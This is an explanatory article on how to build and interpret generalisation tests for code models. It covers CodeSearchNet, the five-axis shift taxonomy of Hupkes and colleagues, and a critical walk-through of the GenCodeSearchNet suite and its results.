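# Building a generalisation test suite for code models: covariate shift, cross-language transfer and cross-domain transfer

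## Code models and the limits of an ordinary test set

A code model is a language model that reads or writes source code. Programmers use code models to complete a line, find a function in a large codebase, explain what a function does, fix a bug or write a whole program from a description. A generalisation test suite for code models is a set of tests whose data differ from a model's training data in known ways, such as different variable names, another programming language or software written for another purpose. Researchers use it to measure how well skills learned on one kind of code carry over to another and, when they don't, to identify which difference caused the failure.

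In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations of code models tacitly assume that training and test data are alike. Software in use soon diverges from the training data as libraries change their interfaces, developers come and go, and programming habits shift.

### From raw code to a working model

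Developers build a code model in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model starts with random parameters and learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous unlabelled corpus from the tokens before it. Each prediction is followed by a small adjustment to the parameters that makes the actual next token more probable. Some models also learn to fill in missing code from the code above and below it, which is useful in an editor when the cursor is in the middle of a file. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists the main open corpora, including The Stack v2, which holds 32.1 terabytes in more than 600 programming languages. Many developers then continue pretraining on a narrower corpus to suit the model to one field.

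Next, in fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of an input and a desired output, such as a description and a function that fits it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer without being given a desired output, a scorer rates that answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the score can come from running the program.

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) used both stages on a model with 30 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model. They then sampled 16 attempts at each of a set of competition problems, compiled and ran every attempt, and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. The method compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all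 16 attempts get the same reward. On the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students with a maximum of 600 points, the model's score rose from 130 to 280 after fine-tuning and to 291 after reinforcement learning. A larger system from the same project scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

A user can also skip task training and describe the task in the prompt, which is called zero-shot use. In *GenCodeSearchNet*, Diera, Dahou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two small models on Python code search and ran much larger GPT models zero-shot on the same tests. Zero-shot means only that the model had no task-specific training. Its pretraining corpus may well have included the task, or even the test items. For the same reason, a test set can be new relative to a model's fine-tuning data but overlap with its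 pretraining data.

### Tasks and scores

*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contains ten tasks that cover most of what programmers want from a code model. The following tasks matter most for generalisation tests.

| Task | The model receives | The model returns | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search as matching | a description and one piece of code | whether the two fit | accuracy |
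| Code search as ranking | a description and a pool of candidates | the candidates in order of fit | mean reciprocal rank |
| Classification | a piece of code | a label from a fixed list, such as "defective" | accuracy |
| Summarisation | a function | a short description | BLEU |
| Generation | a description, often with the function's first line | working code | pass@1 |
| Translation | code in one programming language | equivalent code in another | exact match, BLEU |

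Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. In the matching task, Diera and colleagues use equal numbers of fitting and non-fitting pairs, so blind guessing gives 50% accuracy. They draw the non-fitting descriptions at random from the same data set, which makes them easy to reject. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which the models tested rejected every randomly chosen wrong description as long as the code kept its original names. High accuracy on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model could tell apart two functions that do nearly the same thing.

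Ranking is closer to what a search tool does. The usual design has one encoder for text and one for code, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of a matching pair together and pushes the others apart, and a search then returns the code whose vectors lie nearest to the query's. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) scores the result. For a set of queries $Q$, with the correct code for query $i$ at rank $r_i$,

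$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

If three queries have their correct answers at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53. Changes near the top of the ranking affect the score most. Moving a correct answer from first place to second lowers that query's score by 0.5, and moving it from there to tenth lowers it by only another 0.4.

An MRR also means little without the size of the candidate pool. Diera and colleagues rank each correct answer against 99 distractors. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, used 999, and one of Lu and colleagues' search tests ranks all 19,210 functions in its test set for every query. Random ordering yields an MRR of about 0.05 with 100 candidates and less than 0.01 with 1,000, so scores from pools of different sizes are not directly comparable.

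For generation the standard score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt, where "solves" means that the code passes a set of unit tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing $n$ = 200 samples for each problem, counting the $c$ samples that passed, and averaging over all problems the quantity

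$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples picked from the 200 all fail. When $k = 1$, the whole expression reduces to $c/n$. The HumanEval benchmark has 164 handwritten Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex, the model introduced with it, solved 28.8% of them in 2021; by late 2025 the best models solved more than 95%.

Exact match and BLEU compare the output with a reference answer instead of running it. Exact match counts an output as right only if it is identical to the reference. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Both are easy to compute, but they measure the quality of code poorly because a correct program can look nothing like the reference. Chen and colleagues found in their own samples that wrong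 programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. BLEU remains common for one-sentence summaries, which can't be executed, because no other metric is as convenient.

### The CodeSearchNet corpus

Many of the tests in this field derive from one data set, the CodeSearchNet corpus, which GitHub and Microsoft Research released in 2019. Husain and colleagues collected public GitHub repositories that at least one other project used and whose licences allowed redistribution. They split the code into functions and paired each function with its documentation, if it had any. The corpus contains 6,452,446 functions in six languages, of which 2,326,976 have documentation.

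| Language | Functions with documentation | All functions |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 717,313 | 977,821 |
| Java | 542,991 | 1,569,889 |
| Python | 503,502 | 1,156,085 |
| Go | 347,789 | 726,768 |
| JavaScript | 157,988 | 1,857,835 |
| Ruby | 57,393 | 164,048 |

The documentation stands in for a search query. To make it look more like one, Husain and colleagues kept only its first paragraph and dropped texts of fewer than three tokens. They also dropped functions shorter than three lines, functions with "test" in the name, constructors, and near-duplicates, which are common because programmers often copy and paste code.

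Husain and colleagues acknowledged that documentation is an imperfect stand-in for a search query. The same person often writes a function and its documentation at the same time and uses the same words in both, whereas someone searching for code has to use their own words. Some comments are also out of date. To check against real use, they collected 99 queries, mostly from Bing, and had programmers grade about 4,000 results for relevance.

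GitHub's announcement, *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* (2019), presented search as only one possible use of the data. Lu and colleagues took their summarisation data from CodeSearchNet, along with a harder search test in which every function is named "func".

### What a random split measures

The usual way to make a test set is to shuffle all the examples and set some aside. Lu and colleagues did this with Devign, a collection of 27,318 C functions labelled for security defects, using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. All the functions come from two projects, the machine emulator QEMU and the video toolkit FFmpeg. After a shuffle, two functions from the same file, by the same programmer, can easily end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set.

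Statisticians call examples from such a procedure independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The test score is then a fair estimate of how the model will do on further examples from the same source, which for Devign means further functions from QEMU and FFmpeg. A bigger test set would make the estimate more precise, but it would still cover only those two projects. Test data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), which is the only kind a random split produces, and test data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

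A small invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that a company's programmers name their functions well, so that the function with the description "Read a JSON file and return its contents" looks like this:

```python
def read_json_file(path):
    with open(path) as handle:
        return json.load(handle)
```

Now take a crude search program that counts the words a description shares with a function's name and ignores the rest of the code. On a random split it does splendidly. The held-out functions come from the same programmers, their names follow the same habits, and the right one nearly always comes first among 100 candidates, for an MRR close to 1. Then somebody renames things:

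```python
def func(arg_0):
    with open(arg_0) as arg_1:
        return json.load(arg_1)
```

Renaming all 100 candidates "func" doesn't change what they do, but no name then shares a word with any description, so every candidate ties and the MRR falls to the chance level of about 0.05. A better program that followed the body of the function, from opening the file to calling the JSON parser, would score close to 1 both before and after the renaming. The random split can't distinguish the two programs, however many functions from the same company are added to it.

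Real models are less crude, but they raise the same concern. Husain and colleagues remarked in 2019 that search methods seemed to rely mainly on the names of variables and functions, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *CLARC* that recent search models still do worse when neutral placeholders replace the names. Shen and colleagues treat this as shortcut learning, in which a model does well on standard tests by using a cue that stops being reliable elsewhere. They do not regard using names as a mistake in itself. Good names help human readers too, and names in ordinary code are usually right. Relying on them does harm where they are missing or misleading, as in decompiled or deliberately obfuscated code.

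Splitting by project instead of by function is a partial remedy. CodeSearchNet already keeps all code from one repository in the same partition, according to Weights & Biases' *CodeSearchNet by GitHub*, the benchmark's public page. This prevents a model from benefiting from training on similar functions from the same project as the test functions. But the training and test projects can still share coding habits, and popular open-source libraries share many, such as using descriptive names.

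The corpus's first results show how a held-out score can mislead. Of the models that Husain and colleagues trained, a self-attention network, which takes account of the order and context of words, did best on held-out documentation, with an average MRR of 0.70. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, reached 0.62. On the 99 search queries, the bag-of-words model scored 0.57 and the self-attention network 0.49 on a different ranking measure that gives credit for degrees of relevance. Scores on the two measures can't be compared directly, but the order of the models reversed, so someone who picked a search engine by the held-out score would have picked the worse one. Husain and colleagues attributed the reversal to the training data, because documentation is a poor match for what people type into a search box.

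### One score for each kind of difference

A test on real queries shows that something has gone wrong, but finding out what requires several tests, each differing from the training data in a different way and scored separately. Diera and colleagues report three: robustness to changed queries or code, transfer to other programming languages, and transfer to another field, the statistical analysis of research data.

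Suppose two models take three such tests. The first scores 0.85, 0.80 and 0.15, and the second scores 0.60 on each. Both average 0.60, so a leaderboard that showed only the average would rank them equally. The separate scores show that the first model is the better choice for anyone who does no statistics, and that its developers should probably look for more statistical code to train on. We can't conclude anything so specific about the second model, because its weakness may not come from any of the three differences. Its score on ordinary in-distribution data would help to settle that, so a suite needs that score as well.

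All this assumes that each test differs from the training data in only one way. If the statistical code is also in a language the model never trained on, the 0.15 could come from the field, the language or both.

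## Specifying a generalisation test on five axes

Anyone building a generalisation test needs a way to specify how its data differ from the training data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) propose a scheme for natural language processing (NLP) in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They describe each test on five axes: why researchers run it (motivation), which ability they want to measure (generalisation type), what changes statistically between the data sets (shift type), how that change arose (shift source) and between which stages of model development it occurs (shift locus). Diera and colleagues applied the scheme to code search, arguing that code and human language share many statistical regularities.

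### Motivation and generalisation type

Suppose someone fine-tunes a code search model on Python and tests it on Ruby. The motivation could be practical, if a company wants to know whether its search tool will work on its Ruby code. It could be cognitive, if a psychologist wants to compare the model with human programmers, who usually learn a second language faster than their first. It could be intrinsic, if a researcher wants to know whether the model learned the task as intended, by relating descriptions to what code does and not just to the names in it. It could also be fairness, if the worry is that people who write in less common languages get a worse tool.

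The motivation affects what a result means. If the model fails on Ruby, that is enough to answer the company's question, whatever the cause, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the task properly, which is the intrinsic question. The model may have learned the task and be unable to read Ruby.

The second axis has six values.

| Generalisation type | What should carry over | Example with code |
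|---|---|---|
| Compositional | known parts, in new combinations | train on functions that read files and functions that sort lists; test on functions that do both |
| Structural | correct grammar, whatever the meaning | train on code without nested loops; test whether the model completes nested loops without syntax errors |
| Across tasks | skill at one task, to another | train on summarising and repairing code; test on translating it |
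| Across languages | skill in one language, to another | train on Python; test on Ruby |
| Across domains | skill on one sort of text, to another | train on web servers; test on scientific simulations |
| Robustness | the same task, without cues that only happened to work in training | train on ordinary functions; test on functions with neutral names |

Some of these boundaries are vague. Hupkes and colleagues say that "domain" has no precise definition and use it broadly for collections of texts that differ in topic or style. For code, a domain could be a project, a company or a field of use, so two "cross-domain" results may come from quite different tests. Tasks are somewhat easier to tell apart. Several people independently sorted the tasks in *CrossCodeBench* (2023), a benchmark for generalisation across coding tasks, by type. They reached 85.4% agreement and ended up with seven types.

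### Covariate, label and full shift

The third axis is the formal part of the scheme. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the correct output. In the matching task, $x$ is a description together with a piece of code, and $y$ is "fits" or "does not fit". The probability of drawing a particular example factors into two parts:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor, $p(x)$, describes which inputs occur and how often. The second, $p(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of each output for a given input, and so describes the task. Two data sets can differ in either factor or in both.

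| Shift type | Inputs | Outputs for a given input |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$ | $p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ |
| Label | $p_{\text{test}}(x) = p_{\text{train}}(x)$ | $p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ |
| Full | $p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x)$ | $p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ |

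A model might be trained to predict what programs print, using answers from Python 2. The program `print(7 / 2)` prints 3 in Python 2, which rounds the division of whole numbers down, and 3.5 in Python 3. Testing the model on longer programs with Python 2 answers creates a covariate shift. Testing it on the training programs with Python 3 answers creates a label shift. Testing it on longer programs with Python 3 answers creates a full shift.

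The label shift makes a poor test because a model that answers 3 has learned its training data correctly, and nothing in the input indicates that the answer should now be 3.5. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers therefore tend to treat label shift as an obstacle to remove. One way is to train the model further on the new answers. Another is to add the missing information to the input, here by marking each program "Python 2" or "Python 3", so that every input has one right answer again and only a covariate shift remains. When the change is from one task to another, a prompt that describes the task also supplies the missing information.

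The terms vary between fields. Other authors often use "concept shift" for what the scheme calls label shift. *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* sets out another way to factor the same probability, as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. In work that starts from that version, "label shift" usually means a change in $p(y)$, as when 10% of the functions in the training set are defective but 50% of those in the test set are. Readers who see the term in a paper on code have to check which meaning applies.

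### Who controls the data and the split

The source of a shift matters because it determines how much the experimenter controls. Hupkes and colleagues start from a base distribution that covers all the data in an experiment, and give each example a property $\tau$ (tau), such as its length, its date or its programming language. A partition rule $f$ returns true or false for each value of $\tau$, and each data set consists of the examples for which its own rule returns true:

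$$p(x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}) = p(x_{\text{base}}, y_{\text{base}} \mid f_{\text{train}}(\tau) = \text{true}),$$

$$p(x_{\text{test}}, y_{\text{test}}) = p(x_{\text{base}}, y_{\text{base}} \mid f_{\text{test}}(\tau) = \text{true}).$$

For example, if $\tau$ is the number of lines in a function, $f_{\text{train}}$ could be true for functions of up to 20 lines and $f_{\text{test}}$ for longer ones. A random split fits the same formula if $\tau$ is a random number assigned to each function. The property $\tau$ can also depend on the model, as it does when $\tau$ measures how early in training the model learned an example.

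| Shift source | Who controls the data | Who controls the rule | Example with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | nobody | nobody | train on GitHub projects; test on scripts from a research archive |
| Partitioned natural data | nobody | the experimenter | train on the short functions in a corpus; test on the long ones |
| Generated shift | the experimenter, for one of the two sets | the experimenter, through the design of that set | train on GitHub functions; test on functions with every name replaced |
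| Fully generated | the experimenter | the experimenter | write all the programs from templates; keep some pairs of operations for the test |

More control over the data makes it easier to tell what caused a failure, but the data look less like code a programmer would write. Hupkes and colleagues knew of very few studies that compared results from different sources, so it was largely unknown how well a score on generated programs predicts a score on real ones.

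Almost every natural corpus goes through some cleaning. GenBench, the project Hupkes and colleagues set up around the taxonomy, still counts a cleaned corpus as natural unless the cleaning is part of the generalisation test. Removing functions that don't parse therefore leaves a corpus natural. But when Lu and colleagues replaced the names in their test functions to make search harder, they produced a generated shift.

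### Where the shift lies

The fifth axis has five values, and small changes to the Python and Ruby experiment give an example of each.

- **Train–test:** train a model from scratch on Python search and test it on Ruby.
- **Fine-tune train–test:** take a pretrained model, fine-tune it on Python search and test it on Ruby.
- **Pretrain–train:** pretrain a model on Python, then fine-tune and test it on Ruby, with a random split between the last two.
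- **Pretrain–test:** give a pretrained model the Ruby test with no fine-tuning.
- **Multiple loci:** pretrain a model on English text, fine-tune it on Python and test it on Ruby.

The locus determines which part of the process a bad result calls into question. A pretrain–train shift, for example, tests whether pretraining produced a model that adapts well, but not how the fine-tuned model handles unfamiliar data. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) is one test of how models perform far from their pretraining data. It uses esoteric programming languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes, and uses scores in mainstream languages as the in-distribution reference.

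Strictly speaking, pretraining and fine-tuning data always differ, since no task's data resemble a random sample of a huge general corpus. GenBench accepts this but records a covariate shift between the two only when the experimenter deliberately made them differ. Otherwise nearly every study would get the same label and the axis would be useless for sorting them. The axis's five values also assume at most three stages. Hupkes and colleagues expected to have to extend the axis, and a code model that goes through continued pretraining and reinforcement learning already has more than three.

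### The 2022 review and the problem of assumed shift

To see what researchers were testing, Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on computational linguistics, for titles and abstracts that mentioned generalisation. They kept 449 papers with 619 experiments. One annotator labelled each paper on all five axes, a second checked the labels, and a third helped when the first two could not agree.

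Cross-domain tests were the most common type, at more than 30%, and tests across human languages were among the rarest. The search may have missed some cross-language tests because researchers often write "transfer" instead of "generalisation". Almost half of the experiments used naturally occurring shifts. Only 11% used fully generated data, but these included most of the compositional tests. The most common motivation was practical, but over 20% of the practical studies used artificially split or fully generated data, and Hupkes and colleagues doubted how much those studies could reveal about models in use.

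Most experiments dealt with covariate shift. But a surprisingly large number fitted none of the three definitions, because nobody had checked how the test data related to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues labelled these cases "assumed shift". Some researchers had no access to the training data. Others had access but did no thorough analysis, or relied on general knowledge to argue that a difference between the datasets was plausible.

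The share of assumed shifts had grown over the previous five years, which Hupkes and colleagues called a move in the wrong direction. They reasoned that a high score on a supposedly new kind of input shows generalisation only if the input is new to the model. If the training data contained many similar examples, or the test items themselves, the score may reflect only memorisation. They blamed the growth mainly on huge general-purpose training corpora, many of them not public, and most of the assumed shifts did lie between pretraining and test.

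GenBench describes the label as "hopefully temporarily" included, which now looks optimistic. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that when developers keep a model's parameters private, the truthful entry for overlap with a test set is often "unknown". *OODBench* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, goes further and argues that after training on such broad data, the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is ill-defined, and that leaving a category out of the training set no longer works as a way to build a test.

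Where researchers do have both data sets, they can measure part of the difference. *How different is different?* used a chi-squared test to compare how often each label occurs in pairs of data sets for finding names in text. The GenBench workshop required the paper accompanying each submitted benchmark to discuss the pretraining data and explain how the shift was measured.

### An evaluation card for Python to Ruby

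The same papers had to include an evaluation card, a small form where authors mark each experiment's values on the five axes. The card for a model fine-tuned on Python search and tested on Ruby is filled in as follows.

| Axis | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical | developers want to know whether the tool will work on Ruby |
| Generalisation type | across languages | the task stays the same and the programming language changes |
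| Shift type | covariate | the code looks different, but a match still means the same thing |
| Shift source | naturally occurring | programmers wrote both sets of code for their own purposes |
| Shift locus | fine-tune train–test | the fine-tuning data are in Python and the test data in Ruby |

If the experimenter also wants to compare several pretrained models, the card must list a second shift, from pretraining to fine-tuning. This would normally be a label shift, because the model goes from predicting tokens to judging matches.

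The card has no entry for whether the pretraining corpus contained Ruby, which affects the result. A model that has seen a lot of Ruby only has to transfer the search task, whereas a model that has seen none also has to handle unfamiliar syntax.

The five axes also omit the size of the shift, which Hupkes and colleagues list among the limits of their scheme. A test on an esoteric language is probably much harder than the test on Ruby, but it would get the same five entries. Adding a measured distance helps. Diera and colleagues used total variation distance, which compares how often each token occurs in two data sets and runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no tokens in common. The distance between their Python training set and Ruby test set was 0.30 for the descriptions and 0.56 for the code.

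### When training and test inputs do not overlap

The least secure entry on the card is "covariate". It requires $p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$, and data can confirm this only for inputs that could occur in both sets. Hardly any Ruby function is also a valid Python function. For a Ruby input, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero, so

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(x, y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

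which has no value. Collecting more Python or more Ruby doesn't help. To call the shift covariate is to make a judgement about the task, namely that "does this code do what the description says?" is the same question in both languages.

That seems a safe judgement for matching, but it can be wrong for other tasks. The expression `7 / 2` evaluates to 3.5 in Python 3 and 3 in Ruby. If the task is to predict the value and the input doesn't name the language, this example refutes the claim of a pure covariate shift. Even a thousand expressions with the same value in both languages would not prove the claim, because they don't cover code that is valid in only one language.

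In code generation, the request "write a function that reverses a string" could appear in both data sets, with a Python answer in one and a Ruby answer in the other. This is a label shift, but it becomes a covariate shift if the request names the language. The type of shift between Python and Ruby therefore depends on both the task and the wording of the input.

Hupkes and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point either. They cite a study that tests models on other human languages as an example of full shift, but in the same paper's sample card they record a change of language as a covariate shift. Their convention is to record a covariate shift whenever the underlying task stays the same. They concede that the real difference between two natural distributions is usually impossible to estimate, and say they chose their distinctions for usefulness. Diera and colleagues follow this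 convention and place the covariate shift between programming languages "mainly in the code snippets".

*Beyond reweighting* proposes that the observable size of the covariate shift bounds the change in $p(y \mid x)$, which researchers can't observe. The evidence comes from 680 social-science studies that tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. In that setting, researchers can describe people at different sites by the same variables, such as age, and can measure how the results vary between sites. Using the idea for programming languages would first require showing a similar relation across many pairs of languages, on tasks with known correct outputs.

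### Later work on the scheme

The taxonomy has changed little since 2022. *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, kept the five axes and extended the review to over 700 experiments.

In a study from the project's second workshop, GenBench (2024), Ritam Dutt and colleagues tested language models on several dimensions of generalisation together, using question answering and a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Most models did about equally well, or equally badly, in most of the scenarios. If code models behave the same way, a suite's separate scores will often rise and fall together, and a new test will add less information than its place on the axes suggests. Researchers would still need the separate scores to find the exceptions.

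## GenCodeSearchNet, a suite built on these axes

GenCodeSearchNet, which Diera and colleagues built on the taxonomy in 2023, has one Python data set for fine-tuning and eight test sets that yield three scores. The models they tested are long out of date, but the suite is still a good worked example because it is small enough to check by hand and anyone building another suite will face the same design choices.

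The fine-tuning set contains 251,820 Python functions with their documentation. Fine-tuning is optional and meant for smaller models that never learned to match text with code. Diera and colleagues suggest that everyone who fine-tunes use only this set, so that models can be compared fairly.

| Score | Test set | Fitting pairs | Main difference from the fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | AdvTest | 19,210 | neutral names in the code |
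| Robustness | CoSQA | 10,293 | search queries instead of documentation |
| Cross-language | CodeSearchNet Go | 14,291 | language |
| Cross-language | CodeSearchNet Java | 26,909 | language |
| Cross-language | CodeSearchNet JavaScript | 6,483 | language |
| Cross-language | CodeSearchNet PHP | 29,391 | language |
| Cross-language | CodeSearchNet Ruby | 2,279 | language |
| Cross-language and domain | StatCodeSearch | 1,070 | language and field (R code for statistics) |

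### The seven existing test sets

AdvTest and the fine-tuning set both come from Lu and colleagues, who started from the Python part of CodeSearchNet. They removed functions that don't parse and documentation that was not in English, contained web links, or was very short or very long. They then renamed every function to "func" and every variable to a numbered placeholder in the validation and test sets, but not in the training set. Library calls kept their names, so a model can still get some help from names. In the example they print, a function that searches a text for patterns still contains `re.findall`. Even so, the same renaming on CodeSearchNet's Python data cut the MRR of CodeBERT, an encoder trained on text and code, from 0.869 to 0.507. For RoBERTa, a similar encoder trained on text alone, the MRR fell from 0.809 to 0.419.

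CoSQA keeps the names in the code but changes the descriptions. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) paired Python functions from CodeSearchNet with real queries from Bing search logs. They kept queries that contained the word "python" and removed those about debugging, concepts or the use of tools. They then used a CodeBERT encoder to find the most similar query for each function, and discarded every pair with a similarity below 0.5. At least three people judged each of the remaining 20,604 pairs. Diera and colleagues used the 10,293 pairs in the training set that the annotators had accepted.

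This way of choosing pairs probably makes the test easier than real search. One encoder had already rated every query as similar to its function, so queries worded quite differently from the right code are likely to be rare. Testing on the training part of a public data set is also risky, because the training data of any model trained on CoSQA already includes the answers.

The other five existing sets are CodeSearchNet's test functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Ruby. Diera and colleagues left out the Python functions because AdvTest already covers Python. But AdvTest replaces the names in its Python code, so the suite has no in-distribution score to compare the other scores with.

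### How StatCodeSearch was made

The new test set, StatCodeSearch, contains R code. R is a statistical language that many psychologists and social scientists use but that is underrepresented on GitHub. The scripts come from the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where researchers share the data and code behind their articles. Such scripts rely heavily on library functions and seldom contain explicit loops or branches.

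Diera and colleagues found 11,775 R projects on the site and kept the 2,832 whose licences allowed reuse. They then split the scripts into pairs, treating each run of comment lines as a description of the code between it and the next comment. This produced 40,041 pairs, but many were useless because a comment in a script can be a heading, or can describe only the first of the ten lines below it.

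GPT-3.5 Turbo did the first round of filtering. It sorted the comments into four classes (statistical tests, statistical modelling, visualisation and data variables) and marked the rest as irrelevant, which left 10,137 pairs. The prompt contained only the comment, so this step could not detect code that didn't match its description. Diera and colleagues checked for such mismatches when they reviewed the remaining pairs by hand, and they kept 1,070, fewer than 3% of those they had extracted.

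A typical short pair has the description "Calculate overall mean standard length (Ls)" and this code:

```r
Ls <- mean(standard.length, na.rm = TRUE)
```

A search program that only counted shared words would probably find it. Some other pairs are unfairly hard. Two descriptions of drawing networks are paired with identical code, which loads the plotting package qgraph. If both copies are among the candidates, a model has no way to distinguish the one that counts as correct.

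### The first results

Diera and colleagues ran five models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and also ran CodeT5+ without fine-tuning. CodeT5+ is a small model pretrained on several code tasks, including matching text with code. They also used two OpenAI models zero-shot: GPT-3.5 Turbo for matching and the embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 (Ada 2) for ranking.

Fine-tuned models ranked the 100 candidates by reading the description together with each one in turn and scoring how well the pair matched. Zero-shot models ranked them in the usual way, by comparing separate vectors for text and code. Each cell below gives matching accuracy first and MRR second.

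| Model | AdvTest | CoSQA | CodeSearchNet, mean of five languages | StatCodeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 84.4% / 0.385 | 96.0% / 0.044 | 92.6% / 0.105 | 89.6% / 0.056 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 88.6% / 0.419 | 97.6% / 0.109 | 90.6% / 0.091 | 96.1% / 0.025 |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | 90.0% / 0.277 | 97.7% / 0.048 | 87.3% / 0.062 | 90.6% / 0.058 |
| CodeT5+, zero-shot | – / 0.855 | – / 0.797 | – / 0.820 | – / 0.631 |
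| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 56.9% / – | 32.8% / – | 58.8% / – | 62.7% / – |
| Ada 2, zero-shot | – / 0.826 | – / 0.944 | – / 0.885 | – / 0.795 |

To three decimals, the chance level for 100 candidates is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=1}^{100}\frac{1}{r} \approx 0.052.$$

The fine-tuned models were therefore right about 90% of the time in matching, but outside AdvTest their rankings were little better than chance, and sometimes worse. Ada 2 ranked far better, with an MRR of 0.885 for robustness, 0.840 for cross-language transfer and 0.795 for cross-domain transfer. Both Ada 2 and zero-shot CodeT5+ scored lowest on StatCodeSearch. Diera and colleagues suggest contamination as a possible reason. The other test sets come from GitHub and may have been in the models' pretraining data, whereas the OSF scripts in StatCodeSearch probably were not.

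Diera and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models overfitted, learning peculiarities of the Python training pairs that don't hold elsewhere. The clearest evidence seems to be CodeT5+, whose MRR on AdvTest is 0.855 without fine-tuning and 0.277 with it. But the version without fine-tuning ranks by comparing vectors, while the fine-tuned version uses a newly trained classifier. Some of the drop may come from giving up vector comparison, which pretraining had prepared the model for, and the experiment can't show how much.

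GenCodeSearchNet also quotes results from CodeBERT's developers, who fine-tuned the model on each language separately. After training on Ruby, it reached an MRR of 0.693 on Ruby functions, compared with 0.145 after training on Python. The first figure is for 999 distractors and the second for only 99, which is an easier test, so the gap would be larger with equal numbers of distractors.

GPT-3.5's 32.8% on CoSQA is also odd, because it is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Either the model is systematically wrong, or the scoring counts some of its replies as wrong regardless of what they mean. Diera and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's matching results in general as "hardly better than chance" and don't discuss this one.

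### One test set with half the weight

The domain score comes only from StatCodeSearch, which is entirely in R. The suite has no R code from outside statistics and no statistical code in another language, so the effects of field and language on the score can't be separated.

Besides language and field, the datasets differ in the kind of code and comments they contain. The fine-tuning data are whole functions with documentation written for other programmers, while StatCodeSearch contains script fragments with comments that researchers may have written only for themselves. If Diera and colleagues are right about contamination, the models' previous exposure to the data also differs. They propose adding statistical code in Python, SPSS, Stata and SAS, and the Python part would hold the language constant. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026), a later benchmark, gives separate results for scientific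 fields and for programming languages.

StatCodeSearch also counts towards the cross-language score, where it has as much weight as the other five languages together. Let $A$ be a model's result on AdvTest, $C$ on CoSQA, $L$ its mean over the five CodeSearchNet languages, and $S$ its result on StatCodeSearch. Diera and colleagues take the plain average of the three scores as a combined score, which works out as

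$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{A+C}{2}+\frac{L+S}{2}+S\right)=\frac{A}{6}+\frac{C}{6}+\frac{L}{6}+\frac{S}{2}.$$

GenCodeSearchNet doesn't mention that, as a result, half of the combined score depends on 1,070 pairs, or 1% of the test data. Each of the other languages counts for one thirtieth of the score. With equal weights for all eight test sets, the combined MRR of zero-shot CodeT5+ would rise from 0.727 to 0.798, and that of Ada 2 from 0.840 to 0.874.

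Using StatCodeSearch in both the domain and cross-language scores also links them. If a model gains 0.10 on StatCodeSearch and nothing anywhere else, its domain score rises by 0.10 and its cross-language score by 0.05. A reader who saw only the three scores might conclude that the model had got better at programming languages in general.

The robustness score has a similar weakness, because it averages results from a change in the code with results from a change in the descriptions. Zero-shot CodeT5+ scored higher than Ada 2 on AdvTest (0.855 against 0.826) but lower on CoSQA (0.797 against 0.944). Ada 2 therefore has the higher robustness average (0.885 against 0.826), even though CodeT5+ would have been the better choice for searching code with poor names.

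### Where the shifts come from

Diera and colleagues classify all the shifts in the suite as naturally occurring. This is wrong for AdvTest, because renaming produces a generated shift. Running a model on the same functions before and after the renaming would isolate the effect of the names, but GenCodeSearchNet leaves out the original Python test functions.
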